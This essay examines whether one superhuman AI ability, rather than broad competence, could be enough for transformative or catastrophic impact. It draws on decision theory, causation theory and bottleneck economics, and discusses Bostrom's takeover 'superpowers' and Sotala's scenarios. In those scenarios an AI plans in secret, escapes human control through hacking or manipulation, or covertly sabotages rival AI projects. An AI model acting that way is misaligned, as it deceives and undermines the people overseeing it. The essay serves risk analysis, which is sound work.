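# Whether one superhuman AI capability is enough for transformative or catastrophic impact

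## The claim and the rule behind it

An AI system that is far better than any person at one task may be enough to transform society or cause a catastrophe, even if it is mediocre at nearly everything else. People who accept this claim conclude that governments and developers should judge an AI system by its strongest ability, because its average and weakest abilities are poor measures of its potential impact.

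The field's usual terms, "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence", both describe a system with roughly the whole range of human abilities. Someone who knows only those terms will naturally assume, contrary to the claim, that AI will have large effects only once it has all of them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object to the terms because they think AI could change society enormously without human-level cognitive abilities. It is harder to say whether a single ability could do this. The answer depends partly on facts about AI, and partly on how one reaches an overall judgment from uneven abilities and how big a change must be to count.

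### From a profile to a verdict

A capability profile lists a system's levels of ability, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, in n separate domains, such as writing software, planning laboratory work or persuading people. The peak is the highest of these levels. Breadth is the number of domains in which the system reaches a given level, so the same system can have a large breadth at level 50 and a breadth of one at level 90.

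Anyone who has to decide whether a system is useful, or dangerous, or fit for some job must get from the list to a single answer. Under a compensatory rule, strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. The simplest such rule is the average:

average = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

A conjunctive rule is stricter. A system meets it only by reaching the threshold in every listed domain. Driving tests work this way, and no amount of skill at parking will rescue a candidate who runs a red light. If the threshold is the same number T in every domain, checking the lowest score is enough:

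minimum(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) ≥ T

Under a disjunctive rule, also called a peak-based rule, one domain at the threshold is enough, whichever domain it is. A football team hires a kicker for his kicking and does not much mind how he tackles. With a common threshold, only the highest score matters:

maximum(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) ≥ T

Take two imaginary systems, each with scores out of 100 in four domains.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
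|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 40 | 30 | 35 | 50 | 30 | 95 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

People who agree on every score can still disagree about which system is ahead, because the result depends on how they combine the scores. System A wins by the maximum, 95 to 60, but loses by the average, 50 to 60, and by the minimum, 30 to 60.

An average can also rank system A above system B if it gives the important domain more weight. If the other three domains share the remaining weight equally, system A overtakes system B once domain 1 carries more than five twelfths of the total, about 42 percent. But whoever sets the weights has to know beforehand which domain will matter, which isn't necessary when using the maximum.

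Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, treat the disjunctive and conjunctive rules as the two extremes of a general rule, which accepts an option that is satisfactory on at least t of m criteria. Setting t = 1 gives the disjunctive rule, t = m gives the conjunctive rule, and values in between require more than one criterion but not all. The threshold for a satisfactory score matters as much as t does. At a threshold of 50, both systems in the table pass the disjunctive rule, but only system B passes when t is 2 or more. At a threshold of 90, system A passes only the disjunctive rule, and system B doesn't pass for any t.

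Kohli and Jedidi also give an example of two rules that fit the same data but disagree about an unusual case. They used records of 569 patients with breast lumps, 212 of them malignant, to predict malignancy from seven features of the cells. A logistic regression, which is compensatory, fitted the records almost exactly as well as a rule that required two of the seven features. For a hypothetical sample with low values on two informative features and high values on the other five, the regression gave a chance of cancer of about 0.2 percent, while the two-of-seven rule gave more than 50 percent. The records could not show which prediction was right because they contained no such sample, as cancerous cells tend to change in several ways at once.

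Human abilities also tend to rise together, though less tightly, so judging people by their average ability does not often give a very different result from judging them by their strongest one. An AI system can have a profile of abilities that no person has, and then the answer depends on which rule is used.

We can say whether a 95 in one domain is higher than a 60 in another only if the two scales are comparable. MacCrimmon (1968) raised this problem for both the minimum and the maximum in *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a survey of decision methods for the RAND Corporation. If one option's best score is for range and another's is for speed, comparing them means comparing miles with hours. The philosophers Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, defend the possibility of such comparisons against a mathematical impossibility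 result, but suspect that no single method will work for all of them.

Giving each domain its own threshold gᵢ avoids part of this problem. A system then meets the disjunctive rule if aᵢ ≥ gᵢ for at least one i. Nobody needs to compare hacking with biology directly, and the levels don't even have to be numbers, as MacCrimmon noted of the conjunctive version. The main difficulty is then choosing the thresholds.

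### Where the rules come from

These rules are much older than the argument about AI and began as ways to choose among people and things. Kohli and Jedidi trace the conjunctive and disjunctive rules to H. M. Johnson in 1935, through a 1951 work by the psychologist Clyde Coombs. Robyn Dawes, also a psychologist, wrote about selection by several criteria in a 1964 article. The rules were typically used for screening, as when an employer with many job applications or a bank with many mortgage requests wants to narrow them down before looking closely at any.

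Hiring is an obvious use for the conjunctive rule. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) gives the example of a would-be pilot whose intelligence cannot make up for poor eyesight. There is also a case for averaging in hiring. Iowa State University's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* summarises a 2018 analysis by Ock and Oswald, in which a combined score often preserves more information and picks better performers, while a series of cut-offs saves money because fewer applicants reach the expensive tests.

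The disjunctive rule has found less support. In 1970 Hillel Einhorn approximated both the conjunctive and the disjunctive rule with nonlinear formulas, and found that these fitted certain decisions better than a weighted sum did. But in later studies, according to Ogilvie, the disjunctive formula repeatedly described people's judgments so poorly that he left it out of his own experiments. People seem to average an applicant's qualities or look for disqualifying faults, and they seldom judge the applicant by the best quality alone.

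That finding is about habits, so it does not make the rule wrong. If anything, it is a reason to be careful, because an evaluator who relies on a general impression may well underrate a system like A.

MacCrimmon's objection goes deeper because it is about logic. He compared three imaginary weapon systems on six attributes, each scored out of ten. One scored 10 for range and explosive yield but 1 for delivery time. Another scored between 5 and 9 on every attribute, so it ranks above the first by lowest score but below it by highest score. MacCrimmon thought ranking by highest score was a bad general method, because an option with a single 10 and otherwise 2s and 3s would beat one with 9s throughout. He allowed an exception when the decision-maker does not care which single purpose the option serves.

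Danger fits the exception rather well. Someone who wants to do harm with an AI system can choose the task, and will pick one the system does superbly. An official trying to prevent mass deaths considers a biological route to them no better or worse than a digital one. But MacCrimmon's complaint still applies to someone buying a general office assistant.

Einhorn suggested that people also turn to conjunctive rules when accepting a bad option would hurt. In one of his studies, graduating business and engineering students ranked the jobs they might take, and the conjunctive formula matched their choices better than a weighted sum. The two formulas did about equally well when faculty and graduate students rated applicants for graduate school, where a mistake had little effect on the raters. Ogilvie tried to produce the effect through instructions to recruiters and students rating job applicants,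 and got mixed results: the conjunctive formula did about as well as the weighted sum in one experiment when the instructions made mistakes serious, and in the other when they made mistakes minor.

The psychology is shaky, but the reasoning behind it is sound and also applies in the other direction. When approving something dangerous is the worse error, it makes sense to use a rule that one alarming score can trigger, even though it will produce more false alarms. Decision Science News' *Strategies for decision making*, which reproduces definitions from a textbook by Reid Hastie and Dawes, describes one use of the disjunctive strategy as picking out options "for further consideration". A high score on one capability can be a good reason to examine a system more closely, but it doesn't prove that the system will change the world.

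### What counts as superhuman

A system is superhuman at a task if it does the task better than the best human specialists. Surveys of AI progress have often used a lower bar. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked researchers when AI would be able to do various shares of paid human tasks "at or above the level of a typical human". If 50 in the table above is the level of a typical person and 90 is the level of the best specialist, System B is a little better than typical at everything and superhuman at nothing. System A is superhuman in one domain and worse than a typical person in the other three. B would rank ahead of A on a survey question about typical performance, but the claim about peaks concerns A.

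"Superhuman" describes a system's performance on a particular task by a particular measure, never the system as a whole. A program might be faster than every specialist but less accurate than most, so whether to call it superhuman depends on whether speed or accuracy matters for the purpose at hand.

The claim is that there is at least one domain i, and some level gᵢ in it, such that a system with aᵢ ≥ gᵢ could bring about transformative or catastrophic impact even if its levels in other domains were ordinary or poor. Not every superhuman ability is enough, and some are easy to achieve. Pocket calculators have outdone every human at arithmetic for half a century, and nobody worries about them. A sensible disjunctive rule would list only domains for which someone has argued that a high enough level could have such an impact by itself.

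### How large a change counts

Much of the disagreement about the claim is about what "transformative" means. The best-known definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 described transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare his definition with three others and find all four ambiguous. The definitions also differ on whether one capability could be enough. In 2018 Michael Horowitz defined transformative AI as AI that can go "beyond a narrow task" while falling short of superintelligence. Under that definition, a system with one narrow ability cannot be transformative, whatever its effects. Allan Dafoe's definition, from the same year, includes "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and a single military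 capability might plausibly cause a radical change in power.

Karnofsky's standard at least leaves the question open, since it specifies the outcome but not the kind of system that produces it. But it is very demanding. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot average output and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years, and both curves bend sharply upward at the industrial revolution. No single wave of technology since has affected such measures as broadly.

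In the 2019 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead define AI as transformative if it significantly transforms society by replacing humans in 50 percent or more of economically useful work. They observe that people who study AI strategy have no agreed threshold, so the 50 percent figure is their own choice. The definition requires breadth, so a system with one superhuman ability could qualify only if that ability covered at least half of that work. An AI system that enabled a devastating attack would not count as transformative, because it would replace almost nobody at work.

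The survey definition includes narrow systems if enough of them together cover the work. Researchers surveyed in 2018 gave a median estimate of 25 years for a 50 percent chance of a collection of narrow systems doing 90 percent of human tasks, compared with 32.5 years for one broadly capable system. Such a collection is a serious possibility, but evidence for it does not show that a single system with one great strength would be enough.

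Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels of transformative AI instead of a single threshold. All three involve what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI could cause such change mainly in one domain or sector, such as warfare or education, and they compare this to the effect of nuclear weapons on war. Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI could change the basic measures of human progress and well-being as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which is roughly Karnofsky's standard.

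The claim is easy to accept at the narrow level, where one capability only has to cause lasting change in one sector. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that wide use of existing surveillance technology, or of lethal autonomous weapons such as drone swarms, could be enough without any further technical advance. But little follows from the narrow claim, because saying that AI may permanently alter policing is much weaker than saying that it may remake civilisation.

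Electricity is a single technology, but it had wide effects because people could build many other things on it. A narrow AI capability can have wide effects in the same way, so the range of a system's capabilities doesn't determine how far its effects spread.

History supports the claim less at the radical level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence or consensus that any single technology has ever produced change on that scale by itself; clusters of technologies did, perhaps together with other social factors. But they also say that one critical technology seems to have driven each revolution at the start: plant domestication in the agricultural revolution and steam power in the industrial revolution. They add that AI is arguably a method that yields a cluster of technologies. When they sketch how AI might reach the radical level, they mostly imagine systems that can do the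 majority of economically relevant tasks, which again requires broad capabilities. Their other route is the automation of substantial parts of scientific research, which is much closer to a single capability that could change everything else.

A scale of social transformation doesn't measure harm well. Catastrophic impact, as the AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala uses the term, means serious damage worldwide with ten million deaths or more, which doesn't require a change in how people work or what they produce. For example, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put nuclear weapons on the lowest of their three levels of transformation because the weapons' effects have stayed mostly within war and international relations. Yet a large nuclear war could pass Sotala's threshold within hours.

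## The argument that one strength suffices, premise by premise

An early version of the argument appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought AI systems might have very different skills, and he identified six abilities that would be especially useful to a system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists these "superpowers" and their uses.

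| Superpower | What a system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
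| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on a takeover |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A program that hacks better than the best human hacker is superhuman, but it would have the hacking superpower only if it could out-hack every intelligence agency, criminal gang and software company put together.

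His takeover scenario doesn't depend on one superpower for long, either. In it, researchers build a "seed" AI that gets better at improving itself until it does most of that work. Along the way, it may develop all the superpowers it lacked. It then plans in secret and acts openly only when it is ready.

Sotala notes in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have whatever abilities a world takeover requires. He argues that a system with only those abilities would be just as worrying, even though it would be unimpressive in many domains and so would not count as superintelligent. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities. He has no complete list of them, but concentrates on three that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

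Sotala also sets a lower threshold for disaster. Bostrom had written of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough for complete world domination. Sotala adds a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, with ten million deaths as the threshold for catastrophe. An AI system that tried to take over too early might fail and still kill hundreds of millions of people, without ever having had a decisive advantage.

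Sotala uses crucial capabilities to answer a common criticism, that intelligence has many dimensions and so nobody need worry about a machine with more of it than people have. He replies that the machine doesn't have to be ahead in every dimension, "just the ones we care about". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, answers the same criticism by pointing out that houses have many dimensions too, and a mansion can still be a better place to live than a shack. His answer works for a system that is better than people at almost everything, but not for one that scores 95 in one domain and 30 or 40 in the others. That case requires Sotala's answer, along with some way of telling which dimensions matter.

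The same reasoning is a reason not to use "human-level AI" as a warning threshold. People use the phrase for the point at which AI speeds up research, becomes able to seize power, or upends the economy. These events require different abilities, and a system might cause one of them while failing at things any adult can do. A missing ability is reassuring only if the threat requires that ability. For example, a system's inability to feel grief or recognise faces doesn't make anyone safer if it can win a power struggle without doing either.

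### The premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. It goes roughly like this:

1. There is at least one domain in which a high enough superhuman ability would produce transformative or catastrophic impact.
2. AI capability profiles are uneven, so a system may reach that level before it is generally competent.
3. The abilities it still lacks are unnecessary for the impact, or its strengths can replace them, or other people and systems supply them.
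4. So the peak of the profile is what to watch.

The argument's plausibility depends on how high "high enough" is. At Bostrom's bar, a system might out-hack everybody else on Earth combined, and could presumably do terrible damage with that ability alone. But it is hard to believe that such a system would still be mediocre at planning, programming and deceit. If the bar is only just above the best human specialist, such unevenness is easy to accept, because AI systems have passed that level in several domains while remaining useless in others. It is then harder to believe that one ability would be catastrophic, because the best human specialists already exist and the world has so far survived them.

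The argument works only if a single capability becomes dangerous at a level that AI reaches early. Copying may lower the level required. Software often works faster and more cheaply than a person, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once, so a system only slightly better than the best specialist might do things that no specialist has ever had time to do.

### What "suffices" can mean

Strictly speaking, no ability does anything by itself. In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) describes a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot.

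What the investigators mean, according to Mackie, is that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions which together were enough. He called this an INUS condition, from the initials of "insufficient", "necessary", "unnecessary" and "sufficient": an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. If A is the short circuit, B the flammable material and C the absence of a sprinkler, the full conditions for a fire have this form:

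(A and B and C) or (D and E and F) or (G and H and I) or …

Each bracket is a complete recipe, and any one of them will burn the house down.

Mackie also pointed out that people look for causes against a background, which he called the causal field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the example of a man's death. His birth isn't counted among the causes, because the question takes it for granted that he was born. Mackie admitted that it is largely arbitrary whether to count something as background or as one of the conditions. Someone who says a capability "suffices" likewise treats many things as background, such as electricity, the internet, commercial laboratories and a large supply of trusting people. Much of the disagreement about the claim is about whether these things should count as background.

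Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, shows how to measure sufficiency, with the example of a match struck in a room that contains oxygen. The fire needs both, yet everyone blames the match. Pearl defines the probability that X is sufficient for Y by looking at situations in which both are absent and asking how likely Y would be if somebody introduced X:

PS(X) = P(Y would occur if X occurred, given that neither has occurred)

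For the match, this is about the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to 1. For the oxygen, it is about the probability that someone strikes a match, which is tiny. The match counts as the cause because oxygen is nearly always present.

For an AI capability, the corresponding number is the chance that all its complements are in place. Suppose a plan needs four of them, and each is available 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The capability is then sufficient with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If one of the four is available only 5 percent of the time, the probability drops to about 4 percent, even though the AI system is the same.

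In one of Pearl's variations, half of all rooms contain oxygen and half contain a struck match, but they are always the same rooms. Striking a match in one of the other rooms will never start a fire, because none of them has oxygen. Something similar could be true of AI. Plenty of people may have the laboratory, money or access that a plan requires, but if most of them already have the expertise, giving it to everybody else will achieve little. To judge what a capability adds, one has to count how many of the people who lack it have the other things the plan requires.

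The claim that one capability suffices can be read in three ways. The most literal reading is that the capability is enough by itself, with nothing but a computer to run on. Almost no capability meets that standard, since even a perfect hacker needs a network connection and something worth breaking into.

A more reasonable reading is that the capability works together with resources people already supply. Sotala describes an AI system whose only official role is to advise a company. Its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it, so in practice the system is in charge. The company supplies the money, staff and legal standing.

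A system with one great strength might also be able to use it to gain the others. Bostrom's example is a system that is good at AI research and builds itself social skills. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier guide from the same reading group, reports a similar view about three forms of superintelligence: one that is very fast, one composed of many smaller minds, and one that can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Each is best at different tasks, but in the long run each could lead to the others.

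The comments under *Superintelligence 8* debate whether an AI could convert one strength into others. One participant feared an AI system that could only trade shares, because it might gather trillions and give its owners the means to develop more general and more powerful AI. Another thought the world would first close the stock markets and make people buy shares in person, on paper. A third comment describes the trading system growing by hiring people, so it never has to learn their skills.

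The sceptic had the better point, since money is worth something only while other people agree to take it.

 A convertible capability therefore has complements of its own, and the most important is that nobody stops the exchange.

### Is there such a domain?

The level of ability that would be dangerous changes as the world does, so a threshold that is right one year may be too low or too high a few years later. Sotala notes that how skilled an AI must be at biological attack to pose a major risk depends on how good the world is at biological defence. Carlsmith makes the same point about power in general, saying that the tasks that confer it change as technology and society do.

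A catastrophe does not always require a superhuman ability, either. Sotala observes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal. The obstacle in that case is getting the authority, so an AI system that somebody had put in control of the missiles would be dangerous even if it were mediocre at everything.

The rise of humanity may be the best historical evidence for the premise. Bostrom attributes that rise to slightly better mental faculties, which let people pass on culture more effectively than other animals. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* asks why general intelligence should get the credit if humans rose because they could store and communicate information. On that view, one fairly narrow improvement transformed the planet.

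But it took a very long time. Another participant argues that the capabilities of people 20,000 years ago were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet, and that accumulated culture explains most of the difference. A third replies that people had by then spread all over the world, which chimpanzees never did. Early humans also had no rival that understood what was happening and could organise against them. Bostrom argues that strength in only a few narrow areas could be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, but he likewise assumes a patient, unified actor with no opponents.

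Gains in ability also vary widely in how much power they bring, from enormous power to almost none. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and had no comparable effect. Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. We therefore can't infer from the human case how much better than people an AI system would have to be to gain enormous power.

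The premise therefore still needs detailed threat models, but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds a notable lack of them. Most accounts of AI causing human extinction are fairly vague, and few go step by step from what systems can do now to a catastrophe.

Mackie points out that we know sweets cause tooth decay without being able to list everything else that decay requires. But we know this because many people have eaten sweets and had bad teeth. There is no such record of AI catastrophes, so anyone who asserts the premise has to name the other conditions and show that they are likely to be present. They have to do this for each domain separately, because a good case for cyberattacks would not establish one for persuasion.

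### Do great strengths come early?

The claim that AI profiles are uneven is much safer. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales lists things that AI systems already do far better than people, including playing various games, predicting protein structure and rapidly generating images. AlphaGo shows how narrow such a system can be. Carlsmith says that it makes plans, but that its model of the world covers only the Go board.

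Unevenness is also to be expected because abilities improve at different rates. When a system first matches people at a job that takes several skills, the slowest skill to develop has only just become good enough, and the others are probably well past the human level. This only partly supports the argument, because the system couldn't do the job until that last skill was good enough. An early strength is dangerous by itself only if the harmful task doesn't depend on skills that develop later.

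The abilities of general-purpose models may rise together. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, apart from tasks that GPT-3 had already mastered and tasks that neither could do. If this pattern holds, a system's strongest ability may reach a dangerous level only shortly before its other abilities do. The premise would still be true, but less would follow from it, because someone tracking the system's average ability would be warned at about the same time as someone tracking its strongest one.

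### Can a system do without the rest?

Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system requires more than superhuman ability in one area. The system must outperform the best humans at "some set of tasks" that confer significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, though it doesn't need general human-level ability. It must also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what it would gain by having power over people. His reason for the last two conditions is that a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't resist when people try to stop it.

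These conditions make sense for an AI system that acts on its own. But someone using the system to do harm can supply the plan and the understanding of power themselves. A missing ability that could hinder a rogue AI may therefore not hinder a terrorist with an AI assistant, so the argument from a single strength is considerably more convincing for misuse than for takeover.

Sometimes a strength can replace a missing skill. When a computer first beat the world's best chess players, the humans probably still had a better feel for the game. The computer won because it could search so many continuations that its poorer judgement didn't matter. Go programs beat the best human players despite a weakness that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. The weakness involved something like keeping track of the stones needed to complete a ring. Most people would have guessed that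 nobody could become the best player in the world without that skill. The skills people use for a task are evidently a poor guide to what a machine will need.

Both examples have limits. A chess program knows the rules exactly, so it can test millions of moves by computation alone. Outside games, a system often has to run an experiment to find out whether it is right, which is one reason for scepticism about Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI system goes from designing proteins to building tiny factories. The Go programs' weakness became important as soon as opponents knew where to look. A program that predicts protein shapes has no opponents searching for its flaws, but an AI system that people are defending themselves against will.

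People may also supply what the AI lacks. Sotala gives several reasons why developers might voluntarily release a powerful system or put it in charge of a corporation, including competitive pressure, criminal aims, confidence that it is safe, and desperation. In one of his scenarios, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI until the company is too powerful for anyone to stop. But the AI also writes obscure code that finds and sabotages other people's AI projects, so even here strategic skill isn't quite enough without skill in programming and sabotage.

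Sceptics about AI takeover go further, arguing that to defeat humanity a system would have to be close to the best at strategy, persuasion, hacking, scientific research and control of machinery, because it would face capable opponents in each. No human has such a range. Even an Olympic triathlon champion would lose a relay to a team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner. Developers also have little reason to fix a system's flaws outside the domain they built it for, since those flaws need not affect its performance there, just as Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories never hurt his chess. People also control the resources and can delete the system at any time before it rebels.

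One reply is that companies will want AI systems with this range of abilities. Running a multinational corporation takes planning, persuasion, security and engineering, so a system trained for that job would learn much of what a takeover requires. An AI system's abilities may also improve together, unlike an adult human's. The sceptics answer that specialised AI systems will still beat the generalist at each task, and that a system's ability matters relative to that of its rivals, including other AI systems.

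Both sides of that exchange accept that a takeover would require near-best ability in many areas. The reply's case that takeover is possible depends on the prediction that AI will be good at everything, so it is no longer an argument that one strength is enough.

The sceptical case does not count against the claim that a limited AI system could cause a catastrophe. It even includes a story in which a flawed system kills ten million people before anyone stops it, and ten million deaths is exactly Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe. In the story, the shock leads to regulation and better security that make later attempts harder, which may be a reason to expect humanity to survive.

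### From many routes to one peak

The word "disjunctive" can mislead here because writers on AI risk also use it for a kind of risk model. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that in a conjunctive model, disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it is no more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions causes disaster, so it is at least as probable as the most probable condition. Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive. He multiplied the probabilities of its six steps to get a risk of about 5 percent by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. Sotala stresses that there are many routes to disaster, any of which would be enough.

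But even if there are many routes to disaster, one ability may not be enough for any of them. Each bracket in Mackie's formula is a route, and whether a single strength suffices depends on how many of the conditions inside a bracket the AI system has to supply. If there are ten routes and each requires superhuman hacking, persuasion and strategy together, a system with only one of these strengths can't take any of them. One strength is enough, however, if there is a single route that requires only superhuman skill in biology and things that any graduate student has.

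Sotala writes that many "different combinations of various capabilities" could be as dangerous as superintelligence. This supports the claim that there are many routes more directly than the claim that one ability is enough. If a route needs two superhuman abilities, a peak-based rule must list the pair as a single item. Otherwise it will flag a harmless system that has only one of them, or miss a system that has both but is slightly less impressive at each.

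Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and says in a footnote that he has yet to hear a good one. Mackie's analysis suggests why. A threshold in hacking isn't necessary, because there are other routes to disaster, and it isn't sufficient without the other conditions that its own route requires. This doesn't refute the argument, which requires only that some ability be sufficient under realistic background conditions. But it does mean any threshold will misclassify some systems, and whoever sets it has to choose which kind of error to risk. Carlsmith chose to include weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers.

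Even within the crucial domains, if a complement is scarcer than the capability, it may be more useful to track the complement than the AI's peak capability. With nuclear weapons, for example, who can order a launch matters far more than how clever they are.

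## Why building needs every link and breaking needs only one

Economists have a well-developed reason to doubt that one superhuman capability is enough for transformative impact. Most valuable things take many steps to make, and if every step is essential, doing one brilliantly achieves little while the others stay slow or bad. The same reasoning raises a safety concern, because someone who wants to stop the process has to spoil only one step.

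### Chains, sea walls and missiles

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger launched in record cold, which made the rubber rings in its booster joints too brittle to seal. The leak destroyed the shuttle and killed all seven people aboard. As the economics blog Conversable Economist recounts, the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993. In Kremer's model, making something takes n tasks, and qᵢ is the fraction of the product's full value that survives the way somebody does task i. Leaving out capital and a scale factor, the expected output comes from multiplying the fractions:

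output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a product requires twenty tasks and each is done at 95 percent quality, it keeps about 36 percent of its full value. Perfecting one task raises this to 38 percent, while ruining one reduces it to zero. An excellent worker also adds more value alongside other excellent workers, because the gain from one person's higher quality is multiplied by the quality of everyone else's work. Kremer used this to explain why the best workers tend to end up in the same firms.

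If the four domains of the imaginary systems A and B were essential tasks and their scores were percentages, System A, with its 95 and three low scores, would keep about 4 percent of the product's value. System B, with 60 in every domain, would keep 13 percent.

Ten years before Kremer, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the whole island is only as protected as its lowest wall. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. He contrasted it with a ring of missile batteries around a city, all firing at a single incoming nuclear missile. One hit saves the city, so its safety depends only on the best shot.

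The sea wall follows the conjunctive rule and the missile batteries follow the disjunctive one. Here the choice of rule depends on how the outcome comes about, not on the evaluator's taste or caution. Many projects involve both rules. When chemists look for a drug, they need only one good molecule, however many others fail, so the search is a best-shot problem. That molecule then has to pass every stage of testing, and a brilliant search doesn't make patients' bodies respond to it any faster.

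### A speed limit on research

A single formula covers the average, the minimum, the maximum and much in between. The generalised mean of n task outputs r₁, …, rₙ is

mean = [(r₁^θ + r₂^θ + … + rₙ^θ) / n]^(1/θ)

With θ = 1 this is the ordinary average. As θ falls, low values count for more. The mean equals the lowest value when θ is minus infinity and the highest when θ is plus infinity. If two tasks both start at 1 and one improves without limit, the ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean (θ = −1) stays below 2.

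Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a generalised mean of many tasks with θ below zero. Three quantities decide how much AI speeds it up: the share of tasks that machines do (γ), how good they are at those tasks (M), and the strength of the bottlenecks (θ, with lower values meaning stronger ones). "Machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory spends a fixed budget D in whatever way yields the fastest progress. If a machine costs μ and a researcher of productivity H earns w, a unit of work costs μ/M when a machine does it and w/H when a person does. The best achievable rate of progress is then

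progress = K × D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

K stands for everything that better machines leave unchanged at first, such as how hard the field already is.

To find the most that a narrow strength could achieve, suppose the machines begin by merely matching people on cost, so that μ/M and w/H both equal some amount c. The bracket is then c^b, and the whole divisor is just c. Now let M go to infinity. The machine term vanishes, the bracket shrinks to (1 − γ)c^b, and the divisor becomes (1 − γ)^(1/b) × c. Dividing the new rate of progress by the old one cancels c and leaves

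greatest speed-up = (1 − γ)^(−1/b) = (1 − γ)^(−(θ − 1)/θ)

When θ is −1, the exponent is −2. The last row of the table gives this limit, and the rows above it give the speed-up for finite improvements in machines.

| Machines become | They do 10% of tasks | They do 50% | They do 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times better | 1.15 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 times better | 1.21 | 3.3 | 28 |
| Infinitely better | 1.23 | 4 | 100 |

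Machines that do half the tasks infinitely well speed up research less than machines that do nine tenths of them only ten times better. But in the last column, going from ten times better to infinitely better multiplies the speed-up by about 15, because hardly any other work is left to slow research down.

The results depend heavily on θ. If machines do half the tasks, the limit is 8 when θ is −0.5, and it falls towards 2 as θ becomes more negative and the work becomes more like Hirshleifer's sea wall. The best direct evidence is a 2019 study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that it was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. But they studied how a team's results varied with the people on it, so the figure applies to AI only if machines' work combines with people's work in the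 same way that teammates' work combines.

Benjamin Jones also suggests checking whether progress exploded when one important research task became vastly easier. Inverting a large matrix for a regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. He thinks AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has likewise sped up drug design much less than it sped up that one task.

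His own projections start from real budgets instead of cost parity. About a third of research spending goes on non-labour inputs. With θ at −1, making all of those inputs infinitely productive would speed up progress 2.25 times. If AI can take over only half of them, because the rest are buildings, electricity and particle accelerators, the speedup would be 1.44 times. A tenfold acceleration, his threshold for transformative AI, would also require machines to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers do now, however capable the machines were. If they took over 80 percent, becoming about ten times better would be enough.

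These are short-run effects. In fields where each discovery makes the next one harder, the gains shrink over time. Averaging happens again when discoveries reach the economy, because fast progress in solar cells doesn't make up for slow progress in building houses.

All this counts strongly against the claim that one superhuman ability would transform research, but with two qualifications. The first is that the share of tasks an ability covers depends on the field. Programming, for example, could cover nearly every task in software design but very few in particle physics. Knowing that a system has one superhuman ability is therefore not enough to determine γ, which has to be found separately for each field.

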